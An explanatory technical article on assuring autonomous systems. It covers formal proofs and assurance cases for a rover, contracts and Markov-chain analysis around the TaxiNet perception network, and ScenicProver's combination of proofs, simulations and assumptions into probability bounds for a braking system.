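Kind 2 proved R3 from the component contracts only for small grids. It needed minutes for a grid of 3 × 3 cells and hours for 4 × 4, and it did not finish for anything larger. A poster by Bourbouh and colleagues gives 9.08 hours for 4 × 4 and more than two days without a result for 5 × 5. (It also gives 0.487 seconds for 3 × 3, exactly the time it gives for R1, which doesn't fit the paper's "minutes" and may be a copying error.)

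The number of possible situations grows very fast as the grid gets larger. The record of which cells the rover has visited can take 2⁹ = 512 values on a 3 × 3 grid, 65,536 on a 4 × 4 grid and about 34 million on a 5 × 5 grid, before counting the rover's position, the temperatures and the charge. The proof for 16 cells does not carry over to 25 without an argument that grid size makes no difference, and the study does not give one.

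For the route planner, the team switched to Event-B, a method for describing a system with sets and logic and proving statements about it. An Event-B model has two kinds of file, contexts and machines. A context contains fixed facts, including axioms, which are assumed without proof. A machine contains variables, events that change them, and invariants, which must be proved. The team's first machine produces a set of routes, and the second refines the first by choosing the shortest route. The proofs refer to "a grid" and "a set of obstacles" without listing their members, so a larger grid does not make the proofs longer. The prover completed most of them automatically, and the team helped it with the rest.

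The team proved two invariants with this model. R2.5 is that no route includes a cell with an obstacle:

for every route *p* in PlanSet and every cell *x* in *p*: *x* ∉ Obs.

R3.4 requires that the chosen route have no more cells than any other route in PlanSet. The English version, that the rover selects the shortest path to the goal, is a stronger claim. The model limits how many routes the planner generates, so a shorter route may exist that the planner did not generate. This does not endanger the battery, because the interface bases its calculations on the route the rover actually takes.

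Bourbouh and colleagues report encoding six requirements in Event-B. In a table that Farrell and colleagues published later, only two of them, R2.5 and R3.4, are invariants. The other four are axioms in a context, so they are assumed rather than proved. A GSN solution that cited the Event-B model as evidence for all six requirements would be wrong about those four.

| Property | Method | Result |
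|---|---|---|
| R1: the battery never runs out | Kind 2, from component contracts | Proved |
| R3: the rover visits all reachable hot cells | Kind 2, from component contracts | Proved up to 4 × 4 cells |
| R3.3: the goal is the hottest unvisited cell | Kind 2, on a simple implementation | Proved up to 4 × 4 cells |
| R2.5 and R3.4: routes avoid obstacles, and the shortest is chosen | Event-B | Proved for a general grid |
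| Four other requirements in the Event-B model | Event-B | Assumed as axioms |
| R2: the rover never hits an obstacle | None at system level | Not proved |
| The rover is where it believes it is | None | Needs physical tests |

The team's method also includes simulation, but the paper reports no simulation results for these properties. The team did use FRET's simulator to check that the FRETISH sentences had the intended meaning.

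R2 stayed unproved because the team had no CoCoSim model of the vision component. The proof of R2.5 is a much weaker result than a proof of R2 would be, since Obs contains only the obstacles that the planner knows about. If the vision component misses a chair, every route may satisfy R2.5 and the rover may still drive into the chair. The map validator would not detect the error, because it only compares the items on the map with each other. The Event-B model also uses a simple planner that the team wrote for the study, so a company that installed a different planner would have to show that the new one satisfies the same invariants.

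Theorem provers can also handle contracts between components. In *Automated Verification of Robot Software Models with Assume-Guarantee Reasoning in Isabelle/HOL*, Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues prove freedom from deadlock for models that may have infinitely many states. Such a method could in principle remove the limit on grid size, but proving that the rover never gets stuck waiting would not show that it visits every hot cell.

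### Changing the design to make proofs possible

Bourbouh and colleagues first described each cell by its two coordinates, then switched to a single number because the tools could represent it more easily. They made the remaining charge an output of its component, since a contract can only constrain quantities visible from outside, and they rearranged the component hierarchy to suit the proofs. CoCoSim's developers also changed their tool to handle components with a contract but no implementation.

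Such changes can introduce new mistakes. On a 4 × 4 grid numbered row by row from 0, cells 3 and 4 have consecutive numbers but are on opposite sides of the grid. A programmer who treated consecutive numbers as neighbours would let the rover plan a single move from one side of the room to the other. Still, the changes are easy to make while the design is only a diagram, so the team recommends choosing the verification tools early. In a later project on an aircraft engine controller, Farrell and colleagues started from an industrial partner's existing Simulink model and had difficulty attaching contracts to it, apparently because it was so large.

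### The battery requirement in the assurance case

AdvoCATE generated the outline of the GSN argument from the hazards, requirements and results, and the team extended it by hand. The argument about running out of battery has two branches, one for the causes of the hazard and one for the requirements that address it. In the second branch, goal G14 concerns R1. Four goals at the bottom support it:

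- The FRETISH version of R1 expresses the English one correctly.
- CoCoSim's results are trustworthy.
- The different descriptions of the design are consistent.
- CoCoSim's result for R1 is valid.

The theorem belongs under the last goal, together with the assumptions and the properties of other components that it depends on. The other three goals rest largely on reviews and evidence about tools. Some branches are unfinished, and the team calls the case an interim version.

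The consistency goal is the hardest to support. The rover exists as a set of functions in AdvoCATE, a block diagram in Simulink, a program in Lustre and a collection of sets in Event-B. Software translates Simulink into Lustre and FRETISH into contracts, and the team argues separately that these translations are correct. No software translates any of this into Event-B. People compared the models by hand, and no theorem shows that the models describe the same rover. For example, if the Event-B model allowed only moves along rows and columns but the interface also allowed diagonal ones, the rover could clip the corner of an obstacle while following a proved route, and each tool would still report success.

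The links between requirements also depend on people. FRET lets an author make any requirement the child of any other, and Farrell and colleagues note that the tool does not check whether the two are related. For R1 and R3, the proofs from component contracts make up for this, because they would fail if a child requirement were missing. R2 has no such proof, so only human judgement supports the step from "routes avoid known obstacles" and its sibling requirements to "the rover never hits an obstacle".

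Bourbouh and colleagues chose this arrangement deliberately, because translations between formal tools are difficult and sometimes impossible to write, and need assurance themselves. Isabelle/SACM keeps the assurance case inside a proof assistant, so someone must first give every formal result a meaning in a shared mathematical theory. An assurance case outside a proof assistant can refer to any tool's result straight away, but people must check its argument. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) tries to reduce this checking for robots modelled in the RoboChart notation by deriving the formal evidence from the claims in the argument.

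The rover study took a lot of effort. Four specialists had to work together closely to identify the assumptions built into each tool, and they describe much of this work as ad hoc. They could not import some results into AdvoCATE, so they entered the details by hand. One of them, Irfan Sljivo, returned to the problem with two colleagues in *Guided Integration of Formal Verification in Assurance Cases* (2023).

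All the proofs also depend on the rover locating itself correctly, which only physical tests can establish. Bourbouh and colleagues suggest turning requirements that nobody can prove into runtime monitors, which are programs that check the system as it runs and report violations. Farrell and colleagues did this in a later project on a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. They ran the monitors in simulation and on a physical test bed, and found mistakes in the requirements.

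## TaxiNet: contracts around a neural network

The rover team could not prove that the rover never hits an obstacle, because they had no model of its vision component. Researchers face the same problem with TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line while it taxis. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in metres, and the angle between its heading and the line, from a colour image taken by an onboard camera. A controller steers according to these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

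As with the car's camera, nobody can write a full specification for TaxiNet, because it would have to cover every image the camera might take. On a test set of 11,108 images, the average error was about 1.2 m and 7.9°, but an error of 3 m may be harmless in the middle of the taxiway and disastrous at the edge. Researchers have therefore tried to work out which errors the rest of the system can tolerate and how likely the others are.

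### Calculating what the controller needs

In contract terms, the camera and network together must guarantee what the controller and aircraft assume. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used software to calculate that assumption. Some of them had proposed contracts for neural networks in a 2018 white paper but left open how such contracts relate to the safety of the whole system. Their 2023 method starts from the system's safety requirements that the aircraft stay within 8 m of the centre line and within 35° of its direction.

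They divided the taxiway into three strips (left, centre and right) and the heading into three ranges (left, straight and right). The controller can command the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. They first checked the model with perfect estimates and found no way for the aircraft to break either requirement. Then they let the estimates take any value and had the software work backwards from every failure to the estimates that led to it. Removing those estimates leaves the weakest assumption that is enough to keep the modelled aircraft safe. Any network that violates it can cause a failure.

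For example, suppose the aircraft is in the right strip and heading right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning further right would exceed the permitted angle, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates:

- right strip, heading right (correct)
- right strip, heading straight (wrong heading)
- centre strip, heading right (wrong strip)

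TaxiNet may therefore misjudge the strip or the heading here, but not both. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this a local specification. It is less strict than requiring the right answer every time, and engineers can test it on single images for which they know the true position. The project's industrial partner has used such specifications to work out requirements for the network.

The true position is unknown during operation, so the team also calculated a version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. This version can serve as a monitor that stops the aircraft when a sequence of estimates becomes dangerous. The monitor has seven states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 strips instead of three, the monitor has 301 states, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

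The monitor can judge the estimates without knowing where the aircraft is because, in the model, the aircraft starts on the centre line and moves exactly as commanded. The estimates determine the commands, which determine the position. The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of strip and heading that the modelled aircraft can safely reach, so it is tracking the aircraft by dead reckoning. If a crosswind or a slippery surface moved the real aircraft sideways, the monitor would follow the wrong position and could let a dangerous estimate pass. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their guarantee as strong and non-probabilistic, but it depends on how accurately the model represents the aircraft's movement, which engineers have to measure.

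The monitor may also stop the aircraft too often. The team found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. The probabilities in the paper's appendix give about an 8% chance of a stop within the first two decisions. In most of these cases, TaxiNet's estimate makes the controller turn right unnecessarily (a 29% chance), and the next estimate does not make it turn back (a 26% chance). The 8% is not a forecast for a real aircraft, because a single turn in this model moves the aircraft a whole strip sideways, but it shows that a monitor can guarantee safety and still stop the aircraft too often to be useful.

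### Turning a confusion matrix into probabilities

A few months earlier, members of the same group had looked for the probability of a failure instead of a guarantee against one. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. They took the numbers from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state. For the heading, the 11,108 test images gave these results:

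| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left (2,101 images) | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right (1,972 images) | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Each percentage is a count divided by its row total. TaxiNet is much better at recognising a left heading than a right one, possibly because of where the camera is mounted. In the table by Păsăreanu and colleagues, it confused the left side of the line with the right in eight images, and in the matrix above it mistook a right heading for a left one 211 times. They say, however, that it makes no blatant errors such as confusing the two sides.

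A smaller example shows how such a matrix leads to a probability of failure. Suppose an aircraft is either near the line or off it, and the tests gave these counts:

| True position | Estimated near | Estimated off |
|---|---|---|
| Near (1,000 images) | 950 | 50 |
| Off (200 images) | 20 | 180 |

The controller steers the aircraft straight if the estimate is "near" and turns it if the estimate is "off". Turning brings an aircraft back to the line if it is off the line, but takes it away from the line if it is near. An aircraft that is off the line and goes straight leaves the taxiway.

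An aircraft near the line therefore stays there with probability 0.95 and moves away with probability 0.05. Once away from the line, it returns with probability 0.9 and leaves the taxiway with probability 0.1. An aircraft that starts near the line has a 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, chance of leaving the taxiway within two steps and about a 38% chance within 100 steps, although the network was right on 94% of the test images.

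Such a model is called a Markov chain, and a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM does the same calculation for much larger ones. The model's size depends on how many different estimates the controller distinguishes, not on the size of the network, so the method also works for very large networks. For TaxiNet, PRISM analysed 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

The probabilities are estimates. In the small example, the 0.1 comes from only 200 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.066 to 0.149. The interval for the 0.05 runs from 0.038 to 0.065. Repeating the calculation with both low values and then both high values gives 0.25% to 0.98% for two steps and 21% to 60% for 100 steps. Images taken off the line are rarer and contribute more of the uncertainty, so the team should collect more of them.

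Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT for this. It derives a formula for the probability of failure and searches for its lowest and highest values within the intervals. This takes far longer than the PRISM calculation, and FACT did not get beyond four steps within two hours. To get that far, the team had to leave out every error that did not appear in the 2,101 test images, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. Those errors could still occur, although leaving them out made little difference in a comparison over three steps.

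### The run-time guard

The closed-loop study also added a guard that rejects any image matching a pattern of neuron values associated with errors of more than 1 m or 5°. The team found these patterns using 5,554 other images. One pattern, a set of eight inequalities, matched 755 images, and TaxiNet's error exceeded the limit on all of them. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row.

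The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. On those images, TaxiNet chose the right heading range 76% of the time instead of 70%, and the right position range (out of five in this study) 65.8% of the time instead of 62.4%. Because a failure usually takes more than one error, the effect on safety can be larger than these gains in accuracy. With the published probabilities, the chance that the aircraft exceeds 35° by its second decision falls from about 1.0% to 0.4%.

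### Perception contracts

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) covers a lane-tracking electric vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows. Its perception contract is a set of pairs, each matching a true position and heading with an estimate of them, and does not divide the road into a few strips. A pair is allowed only if the controller, acting on that estimate, keeps the vehicle within an invariant already proved for perfect perception. If every estimate the network makes satisfies the contract, the vehicle stays safe.

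The permitted error depends on the vehicle's position and heading. A vehicle in the middle of the lane and parallel to it can tolerate a large error, whereas one at the edge and pointing outwards can tolerate very little. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with a speedometer that may be wrong by 5 mph. A driver who knows the maximum error can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the limit.

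The invariant must tolerate perception errors. Astorga and colleagues first required the vehicle to move closer to the centre line at every step. This requirement is easy to meet with perfect perception, but near the line even a tiny error can put the estimated position on the wrong side. They therefore applied the requirement only when the vehicle was some distance from the line.

To find a contract, a learning program proposes a decision tree that includes the safe estimates seen so far. A solver then searches for an estimate that the tree permits but would break the invariant, and the learning program uses it to correct the tree. Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated images and divided possible positions and headings into 40 regions. In 30 regions, every estimate in the data was safe, and one version of the tool found a contract for each of those regions. An earlier method by Hsieh,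 Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, was faster but described the errors with simple shapes, which left out many safe estimates.

In the other ten regions, the network had already made unsafe estimates. The tool could still write a contract for each one, but the network was known to violate it. An assurance case would have to treat each of these regions as a defeater or keep the vehicle out of it.

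On images from 800 simulated drives, the contracts for safe regions reached a "precision" of up to 99.9%. This is how often a contract correctly sorted new estimates into safe and unsafe ones. It is easy to mistake for how often the network's estimates were safe, which is what an auditor wants to know.

Contracts can catch problems that a test drive would miss. In one simulation, the network treated a three-lane road as a two-lane road, so the vehicle did not steer back towards the centre of its lane. The vehicle stayed within the invariant at low speed, but would not have at a higher speed. The contract rejects the estimate at any speed. A program can check an estimate against the contract only if it has the true position, so this kind of monitoring works in simulators and on test tracks with extra sensors.

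### Finding the conditions in which a contract holds

A perception contract also needs an assumption about light and weather. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for a landing aircraft and a drone that flies through gates. The method identified a low sun as a condition that might make the system unsafe. According to Nautilus, Boeing planned to try perception contracts on an experimental aircraft in 2024.

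In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) made the search for such conditions part of the proof. Their algorithm fits a contract to images from a wide range of conditions, then tries to prove that the aircraft will converge on its planned path for every estimate the contract allows. If the proof fails, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions and tries again. They tested it on a simulated landing from 2.3 km away, varying the brightness and the position of the sun, and on Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare with different amounts of light and snow.

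The result can be used directly in an assurance case as the contract's assumption. But the permitted conditions form irregular regions, so an operator could not always replace them with a simple rule such as a minimum brightness.

The proof has the same gap as the car's contracts. It requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, but sampling can only show that most of them do. Suppose the tests support the claim that 99% of estimates satisfy it. A landing from 2.3 km at 10 m/s takes 230 seconds. At ten images per second, about 23 of the 2,300 estimates could lie outside the contract, and the stability proof does not cover those moments. The algorithm also calculates the percentage on the same images it used to fit the contract. An auditor should ask for a test on new images, because a contract will usually fit the data it came from better than other data.

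*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts in the opposite direction. It starts from an estimate, works out which true states the contract allows for that estimate, and uses a measure of risk to correct the estimate before the controller acts on it. This makes the contract useful in operation, where nobody knows the true position.

### Do the test images represent operation?

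All these methods depend on images. In the closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions do not change. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show how badly these assumptions can fail in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A test set with equal numbers of both would give about 73%, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones.

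Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate confusion matrix for each condition and combine the resulting models in the order in which the conditions occur. If the order is unknown beforehand, they can still calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure. An expert has to list the conditions and supply images for each. If the list contains only "bright" and "dark", the analysis gives no evidence about a wet taxiway at dusk.

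Other researchers replace the camera with a generative model that produces images. A test problem from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* joins such a model to a taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs, few enough for verification tools to handle. They are the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent everything else in the image. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also includes a taxiing example, with a smaller network called TinyTaxiNet, and evaluates the fidelity of its learned models separately. This evaluation is essential because the proof does not cover, for example, glare on a wet surface if the generator never produces it.

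### Errors in successive images

A Markov chain treats each estimate as a new draw from the table. Real images taken a fraction of a second apart look almost the same, so if the network misreads one, it will probably misread the next.

In the small example, the network misread 10% of the images taken off the line. Suppose all these errors came from glare, which is present on one day in ten. On a day with glare, the network would misread every image taken off the line, and the aircraft would leave the taxiway within 100 steps with a probability of over 99%. On the other nine days, it would never leave the taxiway. The average over all days would be about 10%, compared with the 38% that the Markov chain gives. The calculation would overstate the average risk and hide the days on which nobody should use the system.

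The same assumption makes the result for the run-time guard too optimistic. If each image has a 17.9% chance of rejection, independently of the others, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But in fog, the guard might reject every image. Aborts would then be routine, and the assurance case would need evidence that the aircraft can stop safely.

Later studies address parts of this problem. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) samples whole runs independently instead of single images, and uses an interval for each transition probability. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) also uses intervals and allows the error rate to change gradually with the vehicle's state. Its models are conservative with high probability, as it demonstrates for emergency braking. *Conformal Safety Shielding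 for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides a simulated taxiing task into 15 states and uses a separate calibration step to account for the network's uncertainty. None of these methods compensates for conditions missing from the data. Astorga and colleagues left contracts for sequences of images to future work.

The simplest check is to record complete taxi runs, calculate how often one error follows another, and compare that with the error rate in the confusion matrix. If errors cluster, engineers can add the cause to the model, as Watson and colleagues did for light, or add the previous error to the model's state.

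### What a robustness proof adds

A proof of local robustness, the property that Collins checked around recorded inputs for the bearing monitor, does not show that a network's output is correct. TaxiNet misclassified 744 images of an aircraft heading right as heading straight. If a tool proved the network robust around each of these images, the network would give the same wrong output for slightly altered versions of them too.

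A robustness proof can serve as evidence of correctness when it is combined with the true position. If the network's estimate is wrong by 0.4 m on a recorded image, and a proof shows that small changes to the image alter the estimate by at most 0.3 m, then the error on the changed images is at most 0.7 m, provided they still show the same position. An engineer could compare that figure with the error the controller tolerates. But a picture of the same place at night differs in nearly every pixel and is normally far outside the range of changes the proof covers.

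In their study of assumptions, Păsăreanu and colleagues add that it was unclear how to connect proofs about networks to the safety of the whole system. In the closed-loop study, they suggest using robustness checks as run-time guards, on the hypothesis that a network is more likely to be right on images where it is robust. Engineers can test this hypothesis by making a confusion matrix from only the images that pass the check. For TaxiNet, the team had to use neuron patterns instead, partly because it had no access to the training data.

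A proof that the network never mistakes left for right on any image in a defined set could also provide stronger evidence than a zero in a confusion matrix. Someone would still have to show that the set includes the images the network will receive in operation.

### From TaxiNet to foundation models

TaxiNet was built for one task and produces two numbers. Engineers now also want to use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, in vehicles and robots. Some of these models can describe a whole scene in words or turn images directly into actions. In October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues published *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for vehicles, robots and similar systems that use these models.

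They want designers to keep foundation models away from direct control. A model would instead help build an explicit description of the surroundings, such as a list of objects with their positions, and conventional software would plan from that description. A contract for the interface between them would cover units, time limits, weather and sensor quality, and would require the model to output its uncertainty and to return "unknown" when necessary. TaxiNet always outputs two numbers, even if mud covers the lens, so the controller cannot distinguish a guess from a good estimate.

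Zheng and colleagues say that writing such a contract does not guarantee that the model will satisfy it. They also argue that a proof about a model is useful in practice only when someone connects it to the requirements of the whole system. Their proposal includes a monitor and a simpler, verified controller that takes over when the learned one behaves unsafely. This handles what happens after an alarm better than the TaxiNet monitor does, but the simpler controller also needs to know where the vehicle is. If it uses the same camera as the learned controller, it may fail for the same reason.

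The TaxiNet methods will be hard to apply to richer descriptions of a scene. The confusion matrices for TaxiNet needed five position ranges and three heading ranges, whereas a street scene can contain any number of people, vehicles and signs. Designers could reduce the scene to the few facts the controller uses, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and measure errors in those. A model that turns images directly into steering commands produces no intermediate estimate to write a contract about, unless the designers add one.

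## ScenicProver: one probability from proofs, tests and assumptions

A regulator might require a car to stay more than 5 m behind the vehicle in front in at least 90% of cases, and ask the manufacturer to show this with 99% confidence. The manufacturer may have a proof about the brake controller, simulations of the perception system, and written guarantees from the makers of the radar and the laser sensor. The manufacturer can compose the contracts to check whether the parts fit together, but this doesn't give a percentage to report.

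Incer and colleagues (2023) set out the algebra of contracts but left open whether testing could be soundly extended from ordinary properties to contracts. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) offers an answer based on probabilities. The tool builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random surroundings such as traffic scenes. It combines proofs, tests and assumptions into one lower bound for the whole system, and writes an assurance case that shows where the bound came from.

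### Two numbers for each piece of evidence

A Scenic program describes how the surroundings vary, for example how often it rains and how wide the car in front can be. Each time the program runs, it draws one scene, such as a narrow car in snow. A simulator then plays the scene forward step by step and produces a record of all the steps, called a trace. A contract (A, G) holds on a trace if A is false or G is true, and the probability of the contract is the share of traces on which it holds.

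Nobody can calculate this probability exactly for a car with a learned camera system. Vin and colleagues therefore attach two numbers to each piece of evidence, a lower bound *p* on the probability and a confidence *c*. The confidence means that if a team repeated the whole procedure many times, *p* would be at or below the true probability in at least a fraction *c* of the repetitions.

A proof that Lean accepts gives *p* = 1, because the contract then holds on every possible trace, however often each scene occurs. If Lean rejects the proof, *p* is 0. For an assumption, the user enters *p* and *c*, and the tool uses those values as entered. Users can also enter assumptions as placeholders while they decide how to obtain the evidence.

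For tests, the tool calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound, a statistical method from 1934. After *k* successes in *n* independent runs, the bound is the success probability at which a result at least this good would have a chance of exactly 1 − *c*. If there were no failures, the bound satisfies *pⁿ* = 1 − *c*. For 1,000 runs and 99.9% confidence, this gives

*p* = 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.9931.

If the true probability were lower than 0.9931, a team would see 1,000 successes in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. One failure in the 1,000 runs would lower the bound to 0.9908. With 10,000 runs and no failures, it would rise to 0.9993.

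The team has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it kept testing until the bound looked good enough, it would be more likely to stop after a lucky streak, and the true confidence would be lower than 99.9%. ScenicProver uses a fixed number of runs, which the user sets directly or through a time limit.

### Adding up the chances of failure

Suppose the perception contract holds with a probability of at least *p*1 and the actuator contract with a probability of at least *p*2. Perception then fails in at most 1 − *p*1 of all runs, and the actuator in at most 1 − *p*2. In the worst case, they never fail in the same run, so something goes wrong in (1 − *p*1) + (1 − *p*2) of the runs. The probability that both contracts hold is therefore at least

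1 − (1 − *p*1) − (1 − *p*2) = *p*1 + *p*2 − 1.

With 0.9931 for perception and 0.99 for the actuator, the result is 0.9831. Composition uses this rule, and refinement passes the bound on unchanged.

The rule, known as the union bound, does not require the failures to be independent. For example, a wet road may confuse the camera and weaken the brakes at the same time. The failures then overlap, and the system is more reliable than the bound indicates. If the failures were known to be independent, multiplication would give 0.9832, which is only slightly higher than the bound. The gap is much larger when a system has many mediocre parts. For ten components at 0.9 each, multiplication gives 0.35 and the union bound gives 0.

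The two bounds also have to be correct. If one is correct with confidence *c*1, the other with confidence *c*2, and the evidence is independent, then both are correct with confidence *c*1 × *c*2. Two pieces of evidence at 99.9% give 99.8001%. Vin and colleagues assume this independence throughout. For a few pieces of evidence at high confidence, they could drop the assumption and lose little, because the same worst-case argument gives *c*1 + *c*2 − 1, which is 99.8% here.

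A mistake shared between pieces of evidence would distort the result more than the multiplication does. If a team used the same wrong tyre data in its simulations and in its estimate for the actuator, both bounds could be too high. The 99.9% for a test accounts only for chance in sampling the scenes, and the user chooses the 99.9% for an assumption.

### Scenes that need no simulation

The braking system in the study has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and takes the median of their three distance readings. The radar supplier guarantees an error of at most 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide. The laser supplier guarantees the same accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 m of the true distance. The median must then be within 0.1 m too, because it can't fall outside the range between those two readings,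 whatever the camera's reading is. A proof of this covers every scene that meets both conditions.

The remaining scenes need simulations. Vin and colleagues introduce an operation called weak merge to combine the two kinds of result. It takes the contracts (A1, G1) and (A2, G2) and produces a contract that assumes A1 or A2 and guarantees G1 or G2. If one contract guaranteed an error of at most 0.1 m and the other 0.5 m, the merged contract would guarantee only 0.5 m. In the braking study, both guarantee 0.1 m and A2 is the negation of A1, so the merged contract guarantees 0.1 m in every scene.

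If A1 is true in a share *q* of the scenes, the merged contract holds with a probability of at least

*q* × *p*1 + (1 − *q*) × *p*2.

This formula requires *q*, which the team may not know. The tool can do without *q* when a proof covers the scenes that satisfy A1. It draws scenes from the Scenic program and checks whether each satisfies A1. It counts those that do as successes without simulating them, and simulates the rest. It then applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to the combined results.

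Suppose the proof settles 35% of the scenes. Out of about 1,538 scenes drawn, the tool has to simulate only 1,000. If all of those succeed, it can use the bound for 1,538 successes:

| | Simulations only | With a proof for 35% of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations, all successful | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scenes counted | 1,000 | about 1,538 |
| Perception, at 99.9% confidence | 0.9931 | 0.9955 |
| Actuator, assumed at 99.9% confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 |
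| Both together, at 99.8% confidence | 0.9831 | 0.9855 |

Neither total can exceed 0.99, however many simulations the team adds, because the assumed actuator figure subtracts one percentage point. In the right-hand column, that point is already more than twice the allowance for perception, so better evidence about the brakes would help more than another 1,000 simulations.

The saving depends on whether the tool can check the condition before the simulation starts. It can do this for the width of a car and, in this study, the weather, because neither changes during a run. If rain could begin halfway through, the tool would have to simulate the scene to find out whether the proof applied. A condition that both contracts assume needs no advance check, because the proof applies if the condition holds, and the merged contract is automatically true if it fails.

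### The braking study

In the braking study, the safety goal is for the car to always stay more than 5 m behind the one in front. A safety filter takes over from the normal speed controller and brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that the filter achieves this goal. They assumed that full braking lowers the speed by a fixed amount per step in at least 99% of runs, and that the speedometer is exact.

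Pacti, the contract calculator from Incer and colleagues, handled many of the combinations automatically. It does not combine two components that feed each other if their assumptions restrict those inputs, which prevents the circular reasoning that was a risk in the rover's contracts. But the last step, from the parts to the 5 m goal, needed a Lean proof written by hand, because Pacti works with linear inequalities. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, and the number of steps needed to stop has to be rounded up. No algorithm can settle every formula that mixes multiplication and rounding in this way, so a person has to find the proof.

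The generated assurance case is a text file in which each contract appears above the evidence for it. These are its main entries for the braking system:

| Part | Guarantee | Evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, wide car and clear weather | Error at most 0.1 m | Lean proof from two supplier guarantees | 100% |
| Perception, other scenes | Error at most 0.1 m | Simulations | 93.34% |
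| Perception, all scenes | Error at most 0.1 m | Weak merge of the two results above | 95.59% |
| Speedometer | Exact speed | Assumed | 100% |
| Control system | Full braking when too close | Lean proof | 100% |
| Brakes | Fixed loss of speed per step | Assumed | 99% |
| Whole car | Always more than 5 m away | Lean proof from the contracts above | 94.59% |

An auditor can trace the 94.59% figure to the simulations and assumptions behind it. Each set of simulations comes with the name of the Scenic file it used and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. But the headline figure doesn't show how much it depends on assumptions. The supplier guarantees enter the case at 100%, the same value as a Lean proof, and only the word "Assumed" further down distinguishes them.

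The contract for the whole car assumes that neither vehicle goes faster than 5.4 (about 19 km/h if the unit is metres per second) and that the car starts from a standstill at a sufficient distance. If either assumption fails, the contract counts as satisfied even if the cars collide. The probability that the car keeps its distance is therefore at least 94.59% minus the probability that an assumption fails. If 3% of real trips broke the contract's speed limit, the guarantee for all trips would fall to 91.59%.

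Someone should also read the formulas. In the published listing, the formula for the median uses the larger of readings 1 and 2 twice, but one of those should be the larger of readings 1 and 3. This may be a misprint. If the program had the same error, it would output any reading from sensor 2 that was too high. The accuracy proof would still succeed if sensor 2 was the radar or the laser, because the supplier guarantees exclude such readings in the scenes the proof covers.

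### Where the three points came from

After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues could guarantee 94.59% with the supplier guarantees and 91.55% without them, both at 99.8% confidence. They describe the second figure as the result of testing the whole system. According to the generated case, however, that test simulated only the perception system and used the same proofs and the same assumed 99% for the brakes. The comparison therefore measures how much the supplier guarantees add. Simulating the whole car would have required no assumed figure for the brakes, but the result would have depended on the simulator's model of them.

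The two cases give enough detail to show how each guarantee falls short of 100%:

| | Without supplier guarantees | With supplier guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations counted | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Scenes counted | 3,594 | 5,519 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Observed failure rate | 6.12% | 3.57% |
| Margin for limited testing | 1.33% | 0.84% |
| Allowance for the brakes | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Guarantee for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

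Of the total gain of 3.04 points, 0.49 came from the larger number of scenes, which reduced the margin, and 2.55 came from a lower observed failure rate. The lower failure rate is surprising, because skipping simulations should not make the car safer. If the supplier guarantees were true in the simulator, both methods would approach the same failure rate as testing went on.

In the scenes the proof did not cover, perception failed in 197 of 3,643 runs, or 5.4%. These scenes made up about 66% of the total. If perception never failed in the covered scenes, the test without supplier guarantees should have had about 128 failures in its 3,594 runs. It had 220, and a difference of 92 is very unlikely to be due to chance. If all 92 extra failures occurred in covered scenes, perception failed in about 7.5% of those scenes, which were safe according to the proof.

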